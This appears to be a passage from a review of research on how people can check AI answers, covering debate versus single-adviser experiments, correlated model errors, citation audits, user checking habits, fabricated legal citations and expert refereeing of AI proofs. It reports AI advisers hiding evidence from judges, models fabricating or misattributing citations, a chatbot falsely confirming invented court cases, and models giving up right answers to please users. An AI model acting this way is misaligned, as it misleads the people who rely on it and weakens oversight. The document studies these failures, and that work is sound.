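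In 46% of the wrong verdicts after human debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In 52% of those after human consultancies, the adviser had hidden the relevant evidence from the judge. Mistakes caused by missed arguments or evidence should become rarer as debaters become more skilful, but mistakes caused by hidden evidence should become more common as advisers do.

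Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found support for this with AI debaters, mainly GPT-4 Turbo, and questions from the same collection. When they selected arguments for persuasiveness, AI judges became more accurate after debates but less accurate after consultancies. They also measured how judges did with no help at all:

| Judges and debaters | No help | One adviser | Debate |
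|---|---|---|---|
| People judging people (Michael and colleagues) | near 50% | 74% | 84% |
| People judging AI models (Khan and colleagues) | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI models judging AI models (Khan and colleagues) | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The 88% is close to the accuracy of people who have read the story, which Khan and colleagues put at 89% or more. Judges were also more accurate when they were confident after a debate. They were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and got 94% of those right. Letting judges question the debaters made no difference.

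These results depend on a tool that compared each quotation with the story and marked exact matches. Judges were told to trust only marked quotations. Khan and colleagues point out that without such a tool, a debater with the wrong answer could make up a different story, and the judge would have no way to notice. An ordinary chatbot exchange has no such tool, so users have to open the sources to check quotations themselves.

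An ordinary exchange with a chatbot also has no opponent to challenge the answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position as the judge in a consultancy, who hears from a single adviser. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because chatbots aren't assigned a wrong answer half the time, as those advisers are. But a chatbot can argue just as well for a wrong answer it reached by mistake. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes earlier work in which judges agreed more with stronger advisers and became less accurate as a result.

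### Why debate helps less when the judge can see everything

Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested AI judges on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics, code and logic, in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). Debate again beat consultancy, but how it compared with having the judge answer the question directly depended on the type of task. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate offered little benefit over answering directly.

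Debate helps more when the judge can't see the text being debated, probably because the debaters then supply evidence as well as help the judge weigh it. A judge who can already see the whole problem only needs help weighing the evidence, and using that help may require the skill the judge lacks. For example, a judge who can't follow a proof gains little from hearing two models disagree about one of its steps.

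Some questions outside the training data can be answered from a document that the chatbot can open and the user hasn't read. Two models could then compete to quote the relevant passage, much as in the story experiments. For a new proof or an untested hypothesis, there may be no decisive passage to quote, so the user has to judge the reasoning.

Elasky and colleagues studied when a critic helps a judge who can see everything. One model answered a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, a critic chose whether to agree or disagree with the answer, and a weaker model judged it. In three of five combinations of models, adding the critic clearly worked better than having an adviser defend its own answer. The judge accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often.

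The critic made no difference in the other two combinations. There, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judges also checked the answers much less often once they had a critic's opinion, and took that opinion on trust instead of verifying it. With only five combinations, it is hard to separate these two causes from each other or from the models' general ability. All the tasks also had answers that a program could check.

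Rounds of argument after the first critique had no measurable effect on the judge. If the same holds for people, a user can skip the debate, ask for one independent critique and spend the time checking its specific claims.

### Can debate correct people about science they don't know?

Two newer studies used factual claims instead of stories. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested debates about COVID-19. After reading them, human judges were right 70.1% of the time, and AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time. The AI judges may have known many of the answers from their training data.

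*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing unfamiliar questions, at least for the reader. The researchers chose ten scientific and technological topics that few people know about, such as mirror life, and wrote pairs of true and false statements about them. Claude Opus 4.5 played both the debaters and the single adviser. Each participant chose a statement, read a debate or questioned an adviser, and chose again.

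Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after a consultancy. The study involved 507 people, but the percentages for this debate condition correspond to 38 of 92 people before the debate and 53 after. If all 92 had guessed at random, there would be about a 9% chance of at least 53 being right. The debate group also started below chance, so its accuracy would have risen to about 50% on average if everyone had ignored the debate and guessed at random. The experiment is good evidence that debates changed some wrong beliefs, but weaker evidence that they made people reliable judges.

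Combining judgments helped. When Carro and colleagues pooled the judges into groups and weighted each vote by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting the judges discuss the question after the debate did not improve accuracy further. People's confidence was again a useful sign of whether they were right, although less so than in the story experiments. Of the verdicts given with at least 75% confidence, 74% were right.

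Debate had mixed effects on AI judges' accuracy. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered it from 72% to 48% for Gemma 3 4B, a small open model. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be chance. These judges were much more accurate than the human judges before the debates, probably because the facts were in their training data, so they had less to learn from the debates and were more likely to be misled.

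The statements were short factual claims, and no specialist checked them. Claude Opus 4.5 presumably knew much of the science and could argue from it, so the study also can't show what would happen if the debaters lacked that knowledge too.

### Asking a second model

As with human experts, a second model's agreement is worth less the more often the two share mistakes.

Suppose two models each get 20% of questions wrong. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on $0.2 \times 0.2 = 4\%$ of questions. But if the second model fails on 60% of the questions that the first gets wrong, both will be wrong on $0.2 \times 0.6 = 12\%$, three times as many.

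Users see only whether the answers match, so it also matters how often two wrong answers are the same. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured this for 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against the 33% expected from random choices among three wrong options. (This is not the chance that the second model fails when the first does, which is also 60% in the invented example.)

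Using their figure for matching wrong answers, and invented figures for the rest, gives the following results:

| Each model is wrong on | Second fails on this share of the first's errors | Both wrong | First is right if they agree | First is right if they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% (independent) | 4% | 96% | 48% |
| 20% | 60% | 12% | 91% | 38% |
| 60% | 80% | 48% | 49% | 28% |

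In the second row, agreement raises the chance that the first model is right from 80% to 91%, and disagreement lowers it to 38%, which is a strong reason to look further. The third row represents harder, unfamiliar questions, which the first model gets right only 40% of the time. Agreement raises that chance to only about 50%.

Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern in a second collection of 349 models, where most questions had ten options. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices. Models from the same company or with the same underlying design matched more often, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One pair, from Google and Writer, had no publicly known connection but gave the same wrong answer over 99% of the time when both were wrong.

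Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared 130 models with a measure that corrects for accuracy. Without the correction, two very good models would look similar just because both are usually right. The simpler measure that they build on is

$$k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}},$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected if their errors were independent. In the example with 12% shared errors, both models are right on 72% of questions, so $c_{\text{obs}}$ is 0.84. Independence would give $0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68$. The result is $k = 0.16/0.32 = 0.5$, on a scale where 0 means independent errors and 1 means errors on exactly the same questions. Goel and colleagues' own measure also counts two different wrong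 answers as a disagreement and takes account of the probability each model gave to each option.

By this measure, more capable models made more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues also asked models to mark answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes were more like their own, even after a correction for accuracy. A Qwen model with 72 billion parameters marked 71% of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model as right, but 67% of those from a more accurate Llama model.

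Later measurements show that a second model's usefulness depends heavily on the subject and the pair of models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on questions about Colombian law. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but a majority vote can't recover a right answer that only a few models give. Users usually don't know in advance which model is best on a subject, so a vote could still beat choosing a model arbitrarily.

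*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared four pairs of models on graduate-level science questions. In cases where at least one model was wrong, both gave the same wrong answer 2% to 47% of the time, depending on the pair. Some second models could therefore be far more useful for checking than others, but a user with a new question can't easily tell which ones.

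These studies used questions with known answers, mostly multiple-choice, where models are more likely to agree by chance than on open questions. Goel and colleagues found that models' errors were only slightly more similar on the harder questions in their datasets, but those questions were hard for reasons other than being new.

Asking several models to discuss a question until they agree can lower accuracy. Carro and colleagues gave copies of Claude Sonnet 4 different beliefs and required groups of three to reach a consensus, and accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. Discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64% in groups of seven that had different models and personas and didn't have to reach a consensus. A user can also skip the discussion and ask each model in a separate conversation, without showing it the others' answers.

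### Asking the same model "are you sure?"

A model may change its answer when a user questions it. This helps only if the model corrects wrong answers more often than it replaces right ones, and if the user can tell which has happened.

In the trivia experiment described earlier, Kumaran and colleagues also asked Gemma 3 27B to answer again after it had judged its first answer. Accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. Their test statistic implies that roughly 310 of the 7,227 answers changed from wrong to right and about 40 from right to wrong, so most of the roughly 1,770 original errors remained.

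Gemma changed 97% of the wrong answers it had marked as wrong, but only 27% of those it had confirmed. Its replacements for wrong answers were right only about 28–40% of the time. Nothing visible to a user, including the model's stated confidence, predicted which of these replacements were right. A changed answer is therefore best treated as a new unchecked answer, and the change as a reason to consult another source.

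The researchers work at Google DeepMind and tested Google's own model, Gemma, although they found the same main patterns in a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family. Both models are much weaker than current leading ones. The results also may not apply to a sceptical "are you sure?", which hints that the answer is wrong, because Gemma got a neutral request to judge an answer. Michael and colleagues list a tendency to reinforce the user's apparent opinion among the known faults of chatbots, so a model might give up a right answer to please a doubtful user. A user can reduce this risk by asking the model to check the answer without saying what they think of it.

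A model's second attempt at an unfamiliar question draws on the same knowledge as the first unless it searches for new information. Asking for one specific check, such as recalculating a total or finding a counterexample, is more useful to the user than asking for a second verdict.

### AI checkers measured against expert referees

Research proofs are a rare chance to test AI checkers on unfamiliar material, because mathematicians can find errors even in a proof that has never been published. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) used AI-written solutions to research problems from the First Proof project, along with reports on each solution by two or three mathematicians.

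The researchers started with 39 solutions from four AI systems and left out one system whose proofs each contained many errors. They kept only the solutions where the referees agreed that the proof was essentially flawless or needed major revision. That left 16 proofs, 13 of them flawed, with 24 separate errors. Some errors were false or imprecise definitions, and others were claims asserted without an argument.

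The pseudo-formalisation method gives a proof the structure of a formal proof but keeps it in ordinary language. A model first rewrites the proof as small modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument. It then checks each module separately, assuming that the results the module relies on are correct, since other checks cover those. Finally, a model combines the reports and decides which objections are serious.

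A competition problem shows why the division helps. An earlier step had proved that a set can't contain both a number and its negative. A later step took this to mean that all nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign, which doesn't follow because the set could contain 1 and −2. A checker might miss this change in a long proof, but the module put the two claims next to each other.

On the research proofs, both methods used GPT-5.5 with web search, but without access to the project's website:

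| Checker, single run | Share of referees' errors found | Share missed | Share of reported errors that were false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct check of the whole proof | 54% | 46% | 24% |
| Pseudo-formalisation | 66% | 34% | 23% |

There were only 24 errors, so the difference between 54% and 66% is about three errors. Running the checks several times raised the new method's share to 71% but hardly changed the other's. A model matched the checkers' objections to the referees' errors, so some of the matches may be wrong. The selection probably also made the task easier, since proofs on which experts disagree are likely to be harder to judge.

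Barkallah and colleagues ran two further tests with a smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini. On competition problems, both methods found about 90% of the wrong steps after eight runs. On 100 research papers whose authors had later admitted errors, both found only roughly 60% of the 109 known errors after eight runs. Both methods also reported several other errors per paper, though some of these may be real mistakes that the authors never mentioned. Research papers are longer and less familiar than competition solutions, so unfamiliarity may not explain the whole drop.

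Given these miss rates, it is only modest evidence that a proof is right when an AI checker finds no errors in it. The First Proof set has only three correct proofs, too few to show how often a checker would wrongly reject a sound one. A specific objection is more useful than a verdict that the proof is right or wrong, because it points to one step and gives a reason, which a mathematician can often check without refereeing the whole proof.

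## What citations settle, and how often users check them

Citations let readers check an AI answer against sources outside the model. In recent audits, most cited pages exist and are about the right subject, but between a tenth and more than half of citations, depending on the audit, don't support the claims attached to them. People seldom open the cited pages. Answers to unfamiliar questions are harder to check this way, because sources can support every fact in an answer without supporting its conclusion.

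### Four ways a cited answer can fail

*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, separates three questions about a source: whether it exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is good enough for the reader's purpose. A source can fail the third test because it is outdated, weak or wrong. An answer's reasoning can also be wrong even when all its sources pass.

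| Failure | What the reader finds | What it takes to notice |
|---|---|---|
| The source doesn't exist | A dead link or no record | A search for the title |
| The source doesn't support the claim | A real page about something else, or one that stops short of the claim | Reading the relevant passage |
| The source is wrong | A passage that states the claim | Other evidence on the subject |
| The sources support the premises but not the conclusion | Passages that state each premise | Checking the reasoning, or testing the conclusion |

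A claim can be true or false whether or not its cited source supports it. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) describes a model's answer to a question about the long-term safety of mRNA vaccines. The model wrote that efficacy had stayed at about 91% against symptomatic COVID-19, and gave an identifier from PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers. The identifier belongs to a real ophthalmology study that never mentions a vaccine, but the efficacy figure was roughly right and the model had named the correct trial in its text.

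An answer can cite a real source accurately and still be wrong because the source is wrong. In 1998, *The Lancet* published a paper by Andrew Wakefield and colleagues that suggested a link between the MMR vaccine and autism. The journal retracted it in 2010, and large studies have found no such link. An answer that cited the paper as evidence of a link would pass a check that the source exists and a check that it supports the claim.

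### When the premises are right and the conclusion is wrong

A case from cardiology shows the last kind of failure. By the early 1980s, doctors knew that heart attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats were more likely to die, and that certain drugs suppressed extra heartbeats. Many doctors concluded that the drugs would save lives. If a chatbot had existed then and had drawn the same conclusion, citing a paper for each premise, both links would have worked and both papers would have supported the claims attached to them.

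An invented example shows what was missing. Out of 1,000 patients, 300 have frequent extra heartbeats, and 30 of them (10%) die within a year, compared with 28 (4%) of the other 700. A drug suppresses the extra beats in 240 of the 300. If the extra beats cause the additional deaths, the risk for those 240 patients falls from 10% to 4%, and about 10 of them die instead of 24. If the extra beats are only a sign of a damaged heart, 24 still die, plus anyone the drug kills. The two cited facts are compatible with both outcomes.

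The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial settled the matter by giving some patients the drugs and others a placebo. From 1989 onwards, its results showed more than twice as many deaths among patients taking two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, as among those taking the placebo.

The same form of argument can also succeed. In 1986, the information scientist Don Swanson linked papers reporting that fish oil makes blood less viscous with papers reporting unusually viscous blood in people with Raynaud's syndrome, a disorder that cuts off blood flow to the fingers in the cold. He proposed that fish oil might help these patients, and a small trial later found some benefit. Checking the citations would not have shown which of the two inferences was good.

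Answers to unsettled questions usually have this structure. If a source already stated the conclusion, the question would not be new, so sources can at most support the premises. A reader can still ask the model which step connects the premises to the conclusion and whether any source supports it. In the cardiac example, the unsupported step was the claim that the extra beats caused the deaths. A reader who has found that step can ask a specialist about it directly, which is much more specific than asking whether the answer is right.

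### Audits of search, medical and news answers

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), by Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang, is the best-known early audit. Human raters examined answers from four AI search engines to measure citation recall, the share of statements that their citations fully support, and citation precision, the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to. If an answer makes ten statements and correctly cites sources for only two of them, its precision is 100% but its recall is 20%. The four systems averaged 51.5% for recall and 74.5% for precision. Those systems are long obsolete, but later audits use similar measures.

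*When fluency outpaces provenance* describes SourceCheckup, a program that tests whether the sources cited in a medical answer support its statements. In the 2025 SourceCheckup study, valid links did not ensure that the sources fully supported an answer. Even with web search, about 30% of GPT-4o's individual statements lacked support, and nearly half of its replies contained at least one unsupported statement.

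For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters graded about 3,000 answers to news questions from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, serious sourcing problems in 31% and major accuracy problems in 20%. So at least 11% of the answers had a serious sourcing problem without a major accuracy problem. The graders weren't neutral, since their employers compete with chatbots for audiences and produced the journalism that many of the answers drew on. But they judged whether the answers were true as well as whether the sources supported them, which most audits of citations don't do.

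News is often more recent than a model's training data, but somebody had published the answers to these questions, and the journalists knew where to find them.

### Audits of long research reports

A research agent is an AI system that runs many searches and then writes a long report with citations. Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, audited public search engines and research agents in August 2025. They asked 303 questions, of which 168 were on debated issues and 135 came from experts in fields such as meteorology and medicine. An AI judge compared each statement with the text of every source that the system had listed. The results for the research agents were:

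| System | Relevant statements that no listed source supports | Citations that support their statement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 12.5% | 79.1% |
| Gemini deep research | 53.6% | 50.3% |
| YouChat deep research | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 90.2% | 62.1% |
| Perplexity deep research | 97.5% | 58.0% |

The first column doesn't show how many statements were false, because a model can take a true statement from its training data even if none of its listed sources contain it. But for a reader who doesn't know the subject, such a statement is no easier to check than one without a source list.

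There is some reason to doubt the exact figures. The AI judge's verdicts on support correlated at only 0.62 with those of human annotators, and the text of the study gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 40.3% instead of 50.3%. The Perplexity figures are also hard to reconcile with each other. Its average answer had about 30 statements, about seven of them relevant, and about six citations. If 58% of those citations were accurate, the average answer had three or four accurate ones, yet hardly any relevant statements had support. The gap between the best system and the rest is probably real, but the 97.5% figure may be wrong.

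Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested newer models inside a research agent of their own. A program extracted each citation with the sentences it covered and fetched the page. It then checked whether the link worked, whether the page was on the right topic, and whether it supported the claim. The table gives five of the 14 models:

| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim |
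|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Onweller and colleagues call the last measure "factual accuracy", but their judge compared claims only with the cited page, so it measures whether the page supports the claim. A user who glanced at the page would catch few of the failures, because most of the pages that didn't support the claim were still about the right topic.

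The method may exaggerate the failures. When several sentences without citations come before one with a citation, the program treats the citation as covering all of them, although it may not apply to all of them. For the topic check, and perhaps for the support check too, the judge received only the first 5,000 characters of a page. The share of questions on which each model produced a properly cited report is also always a multiple of one thirtieth, which suggests a sample of 30 questions per model instead of the stated 130.

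Onweller and colleagues also varied how many times the agent could search or use other tools. The share of GPT-5.4's claims that the cited pages supported fell from 79% with two uses to 17% with 150. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell from 80% to 58%. The researchers suggest that models confuse facts when they have to combine many sources. The rule for assigning citations could also explain part of the drop, if longer searches led to reports with more uncited sentences. Either way, a long list of sources is not a good reason to trust a report.

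Other audits give quite different rates. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarises two of them. On one set of 100 research tasks, citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's research agent to 94% for Claude with search. On another, which used real requests to Perplexity, the best system scored 65% for citation quality and 68% for factual accuracy. The questions, the judges and the rules for what a citation covers differ between audits, so users can't rely on any of these rates to predict what they will get on their own question.

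Citations can also disappear when a user asks for changes. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) tested how research agents revise their reports. After Perplexity's agent reflected on its own draft, 68% of its reports contained no citations. A request to change the format had the same effect on 21% of its reports. Someone who has checked the sources in a first draft therefore needs to check them again after a revision.

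### Citations on questions that nobody has answered

Jeong's study comes closest to testing unfamiliar questions. It uses 12,553 biomedical research questions that were open when he collected them, such as whether treatments aimed at the brain's waste-clearance system can slow Alzheimer's disease. Three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, answered questions from the collection using ten biomedical search tools. Jeong then checked 4,863 of their citations.

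Only about 35 of the citations, or 0.7%, pointed to something that didn't exist. For the rest, an AI judge read the title and abstract of the cited work and compared them with the claim:

| Model | Real citations checked | Supports the claim | Supports part of it | Doesn't support it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 3,342 | 41.2% | 45.8% | 13.1% |
| Qwen3.6 | 1,210 | 29.8% | 49.9% | 20.2% |
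| GLM-5.1 | 97 | 4.1% | 39.2% | 56.7% |
| All | 4,649 | 37.4% | 46.7% | 15.9% |

A second AI judge put the overall rate of unsupportive citations at 10.6%. In a preliminary check, people without expertise in the subject flagged fewer citations than the AI judges did, and no specialists have checked the verdicts yet. The first judge could be too strict because abstracts leave out much of what a paper contains, but it gave a similar rate when it read the full text of 149 works. The largest uncertainty is probably about partly supportive sources. Whether one is good enough depends on which part of the claim it leaves out, and readers have to open the source to see that.

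The more citations an answer has, the more likely it is that at least one doesn't support its claim. If 15.9% of citations don't support their claims and the failures are independent, the chance that all five citations in an answer support their claims is $0.841^5$, or about 42%.

Jeong also found a much higher rate in the reference answers that an AI model had written for the collection. Nearly all the papers those answers cite exist, but the judge found that 74% of a sample of about 360 citations didn't support the claim. He therefore used the answers only as background when drafting the marking criteria.

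Fabricated citations still occur. Jeong cites a study by Son and colleagues in which almost 54% of the references in mathematical writing were invented. In his own data, GLM-5.1 invented about 15% of its citations, mostly clinical trial registration numbers that it gave from memory. Models with access to search tools don't always use them. On a harder set of questions, GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4 gave more than 60% of their answers without searching.

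Even a citation that passes Jeong's test supports only a background fact. No paper could support a definite answer to one of his questions, because nobody has found the answer yet.

### What citations do to trust

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested whether people trust an answer more when it has citations. In March 2024, 303 people each put ten questions of their own to ChatGPT through a website and rated their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. The site showed each answer with zero, one or five citations. For some participants, the citations were relevant pages, which the researchers had found by searching Google for the text of the answer. For others, they were pages picked at random from the results for other people's questions.

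Answers with citations received higher ratings than answers without, but five citations did no better than one. Ding and colleagues report that even random citations raised trust compared with none, though less than relevant ones did.

Participants gave lower ratings to answers whose citations they had checked. People who already doubted an answer had more reason to check it, so this doesn't show that checking reduced their trust. "Checking" meant only moving the mouse over the citation to see the web address, and the study did not measure the effect of reading the page. Answers with random citations that participants had checked averaged 7.55, about the same as the 7.73 for answers with no citations. Seeing an irrelevant address seems to have cancelled the benefit of having a citation, although this comparison rests on a small part of the data.

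The "relevant" pages came from a search done after ChatGPT had written its answer, and nobody checked that they supported it. The experiment therefore shows that people trust an answer more when it appears to have a source, but not whether they trust well-supported answers more than poorly supported ones. The dermatology study described earlier suggests that experts are also at risk, since physicians gave up right answers more often when they thought a source supported the AI's wrong one. In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, doctors also said that checking an AI model's references gave them a sense of security.

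### How often people open the sources

Browsing logs are better evidence of how often users check citations than surveys are. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. When a page of Google results included an AI summary, they clicked on a link inside the summary in about 1% of visits. Many of those searches were probably for simple facts that didn't need checking, and someone who clicks on an ordinary search result may be checking the summary in another way.

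Ding and colleagues recorded a higher rate with a looser measure. Participants moved the mouse over a citation for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or just under 10%. More than half of the people who saw citations never moved the mouse over one.

Anthropic's *AI Fluency Index* (2026) looked for checking in conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude. Users were somewhat less likely to question facts or reasoning when Claude had produced something that looked finished, such as a document or a program. Conversation logs don't record checks that users make in another window, so they can't show how often people check overall.

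Surveys give much higher figures. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, asked 192 people, nearly all in Germany, Switzerland or Austria, about their use of ChatGPT. Of the 187 who used such models, 38% said they always verified the output, 51% selectively, and 11% never. The 38% is hard to believe, because some participants who claimed to verify everything also reported accepting ChatGPT's summaries without question, and because the researchers recruited partly through their own university, where people may feel they ought to check.

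In *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) watched 16 academic researchers think aloud while each spent half an hour on a task they had already planned to do with an AI model. The researchers didn't know beforehand that the study was about checking. Nine said they didn't trust these models. Even so, six participants noticed inaccuracies and accepted them without looking further, usually because the detail didn't matter for the task. Six put off checking until they needed the information for a paper or thesis.

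The participants checked more when the information was central to their work, when the wording sounded too bold, or when an answer conflicted with something they knew. They were also more careful if they had come across invented references before. Users may also check more when a model expresses doubt, though the evidence is very thin. In a pilot with only six participants, from Sohn, Hong and Park's *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, the rate of opening sources rose from 30% to 70% when answers included "I'm not sure".

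A successful check could also stop people from checking further. One researcher found a quotation from a summary in the paper and didn't check the next two. Suppose a report has 20 citations and three of them don't support their claims. A reader who opens one at random has a 15% chance of finding a bad one, and a reader who opens three has a chance of about 40%. A few good citations are therefore weak evidence about the rest, and it makes more sense to open the ones the conclusion depends on than to choose at random.

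### Why checking only what seems wrong fails on unfamiliar subjects

One participant in the study by Ryser and colleagues wrote, "I only verify them if the answers seem wrong or unclear to me." Another followed "gut instinct". Ryser and colleagues recommend intuition as one aid among several, especially when verification isn't feasible, but warn that it can produce unwarranted confidence.

Intuition about which answers to check is only as good as the user's ability to recognise errors. Suppose, with invented figures, that someone asks 100 questions on a subject they know well and gets 20 wrong answers. They find 14 of the wrong answers suspicious, and 8 of the right ones. They check those 22 answers, correct the 14 errors and accept the other 6. On an unfamiliar subject, the model might get 40 of 100 wrong, and the user might find only 8 of the wrong answers suspicious, along with 9 of the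 right ones. They would then check 17 answers, fewer than on the familiar subject despite twice as many errors, and accept 32 wrong ones.

Visani Scozzi and colleagues observed researchers behaving much like this. When the researchers asked for a summary of a paper they knew, they checked it if it didn't match their memory, but they often accepted summaries of papers that were new to them. One participant, reading about evaluation methods in a field outside her own, came across a concept she didn't know. She said, "I have never heard of this. So this is, I guess, useful," and didn't check it. Others were more careful because they didn't know the subject.

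The rule can also seem to work when it doesn't, because users usually get no sign of the errors they miss and remember only the ones that looked wrong. In the survey, 18% said they had never experienced a hallucination and 14% were unsure. Some of them may have used ChatGPT only for safe tasks, such as shortening their own texts, but others may have missed the errors.

Users may also misjudge an answer to a new question, because a correct one can be surprising and a false one can fit what they already assume. One survey participant had a better rule, and was more likely to verify an answer if a mistake would have serious consequences, if they lacked the knowledge to judge it, or if it seemed illogical. A user can apply the first two tests without having spotted an error.

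Even users who decide to check an answer find sources harder to judge when the subject is unfamiliar. Visani Scozzi and colleagues describe an "illusion of relevance" in which answers began by paraphrasing the question and cited titles that sounded right, but some of the cited works did not support the claims. One participant searched a paper for "mind perception theory" and found nothing, then found the idea after dropping the word "theory". Other searches failed because the model had reworded the source. Another participant, working in a new research area with few relevant papers, asked three times for sources. The model gave invented references in a proper academic format and repeated the same two links, which were only partly relevant.

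### Fabricated citations in court

Lawyers have skipped even the easiest check, whether a source exists. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, lawyers filed a brief that cited several court decisions invented by ChatGPT. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a decision was real and got the reply that it was, and that he could find it in the standard legal databases. Searching one of those databases would have taken minutes. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

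The case received worldwide publicity, but similar cases continued to appear. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin maintains a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, most often citations. By the end of 2025, it listed several hundred decisions from many countries. They involve lawyers as well as people who represent themselves, who may not have access to the databases lawyers use.

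The count can't show what share of filings contain invented citations, because nobody knows how many people use AI to write them. It also leaves out fabrications that nobody noticed and most citations of real decisions that don't support the argument, which take longer to detect. Opposing lawyers and judges have professional reasons to look up each citation, so courts probably catch more of these errors than most other readers of AI answers.

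## What expert review of new AI results has found

In June 2026, specialists refereed 39 AI-written solutions to unpublished research problems in mathematics and accepted 17. An earlier review of 200 AI answers to problems listed as open found that only 13 correctly answered the question the problem's author had meant. Reviewers also found that some correct answers were not new.

### Why the clearest record comes from mathematics

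Mathematicians can find errors in an unpublished proof without an experiment. They also solve many small problems long before they publish the solutions, so they can give a model a question that is new to it and still know the answer.

Few other fields offer both advantages, so expert review is probably more decisive in mathematics than almost anywhere else. A cardiologist who reviewed the argument for using drugs to suppress extra heartbeats in 1985 could have confirmed every source without learning whether the drugs saved lives.

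The models' scores in mathematics don't carry over to other fields. Developers train models heavily on mathematics, partly because programs can grade many of the answers, so models may do worse elsewhere. But a single bad step can ruin a proof, while a report on a company or a disease may still be useful with one mistake in it. The kinds of mistakes models make seem more likely to carry over, such as citing a source for a claim that isn't in it.

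### OpenAI's attempt at the first ten questions

First Proof is a project that tests AI systems on questions from mathematicians' own research. In February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues posted ten questions in *First Proof* that they had solved but never discussed in public. Their proofs were about five pages or less. They put encrypted copies of the answers online and released the answers on 13 February. The encryption kept the answers from the models and let the mathematicians show afterwards that they had already known them.

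The organisers did not grade the attempts. According to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the company ran an unreleased model on all ten questions and at first thought its attempt at the second question was probably correct. Within a week, it concluded that the attempt was wrong after reading the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. It still gave five other attempts a high chance of being correct.

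OpenAI missed the error even though it employs research mathematicians and had strong reason to check carefully before publishing. A user without that expertise would presumably have missed it too. The exercise is weaker evidence of how often the model is right, because staff suggested strategies to it, asked it to expand some proofs after experts had commented, and sometimes chose the best of several attempts.

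### Thirty referees and 39 solutions

The project's next round was much stricter. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran every system themselves on ten new problems in *First Proof Second Batch*, so nobody could help a model or pick its best attempt. OpenAI entered ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. University teams entered three "harnesses", programs that call public models many times and combine the results.

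Thirty specialists refereed the solutions without knowing which system had written them. At least two of them read each solution, and the editors turned their reports into one of four verdicts. A solution with an error could get "minor revisions" only if a mathematician in the field could obviously fix the error without anyone needing to check the fix. A correct and comprehensible solution got at least "minor revisions", however bad its writing or citations were.

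| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
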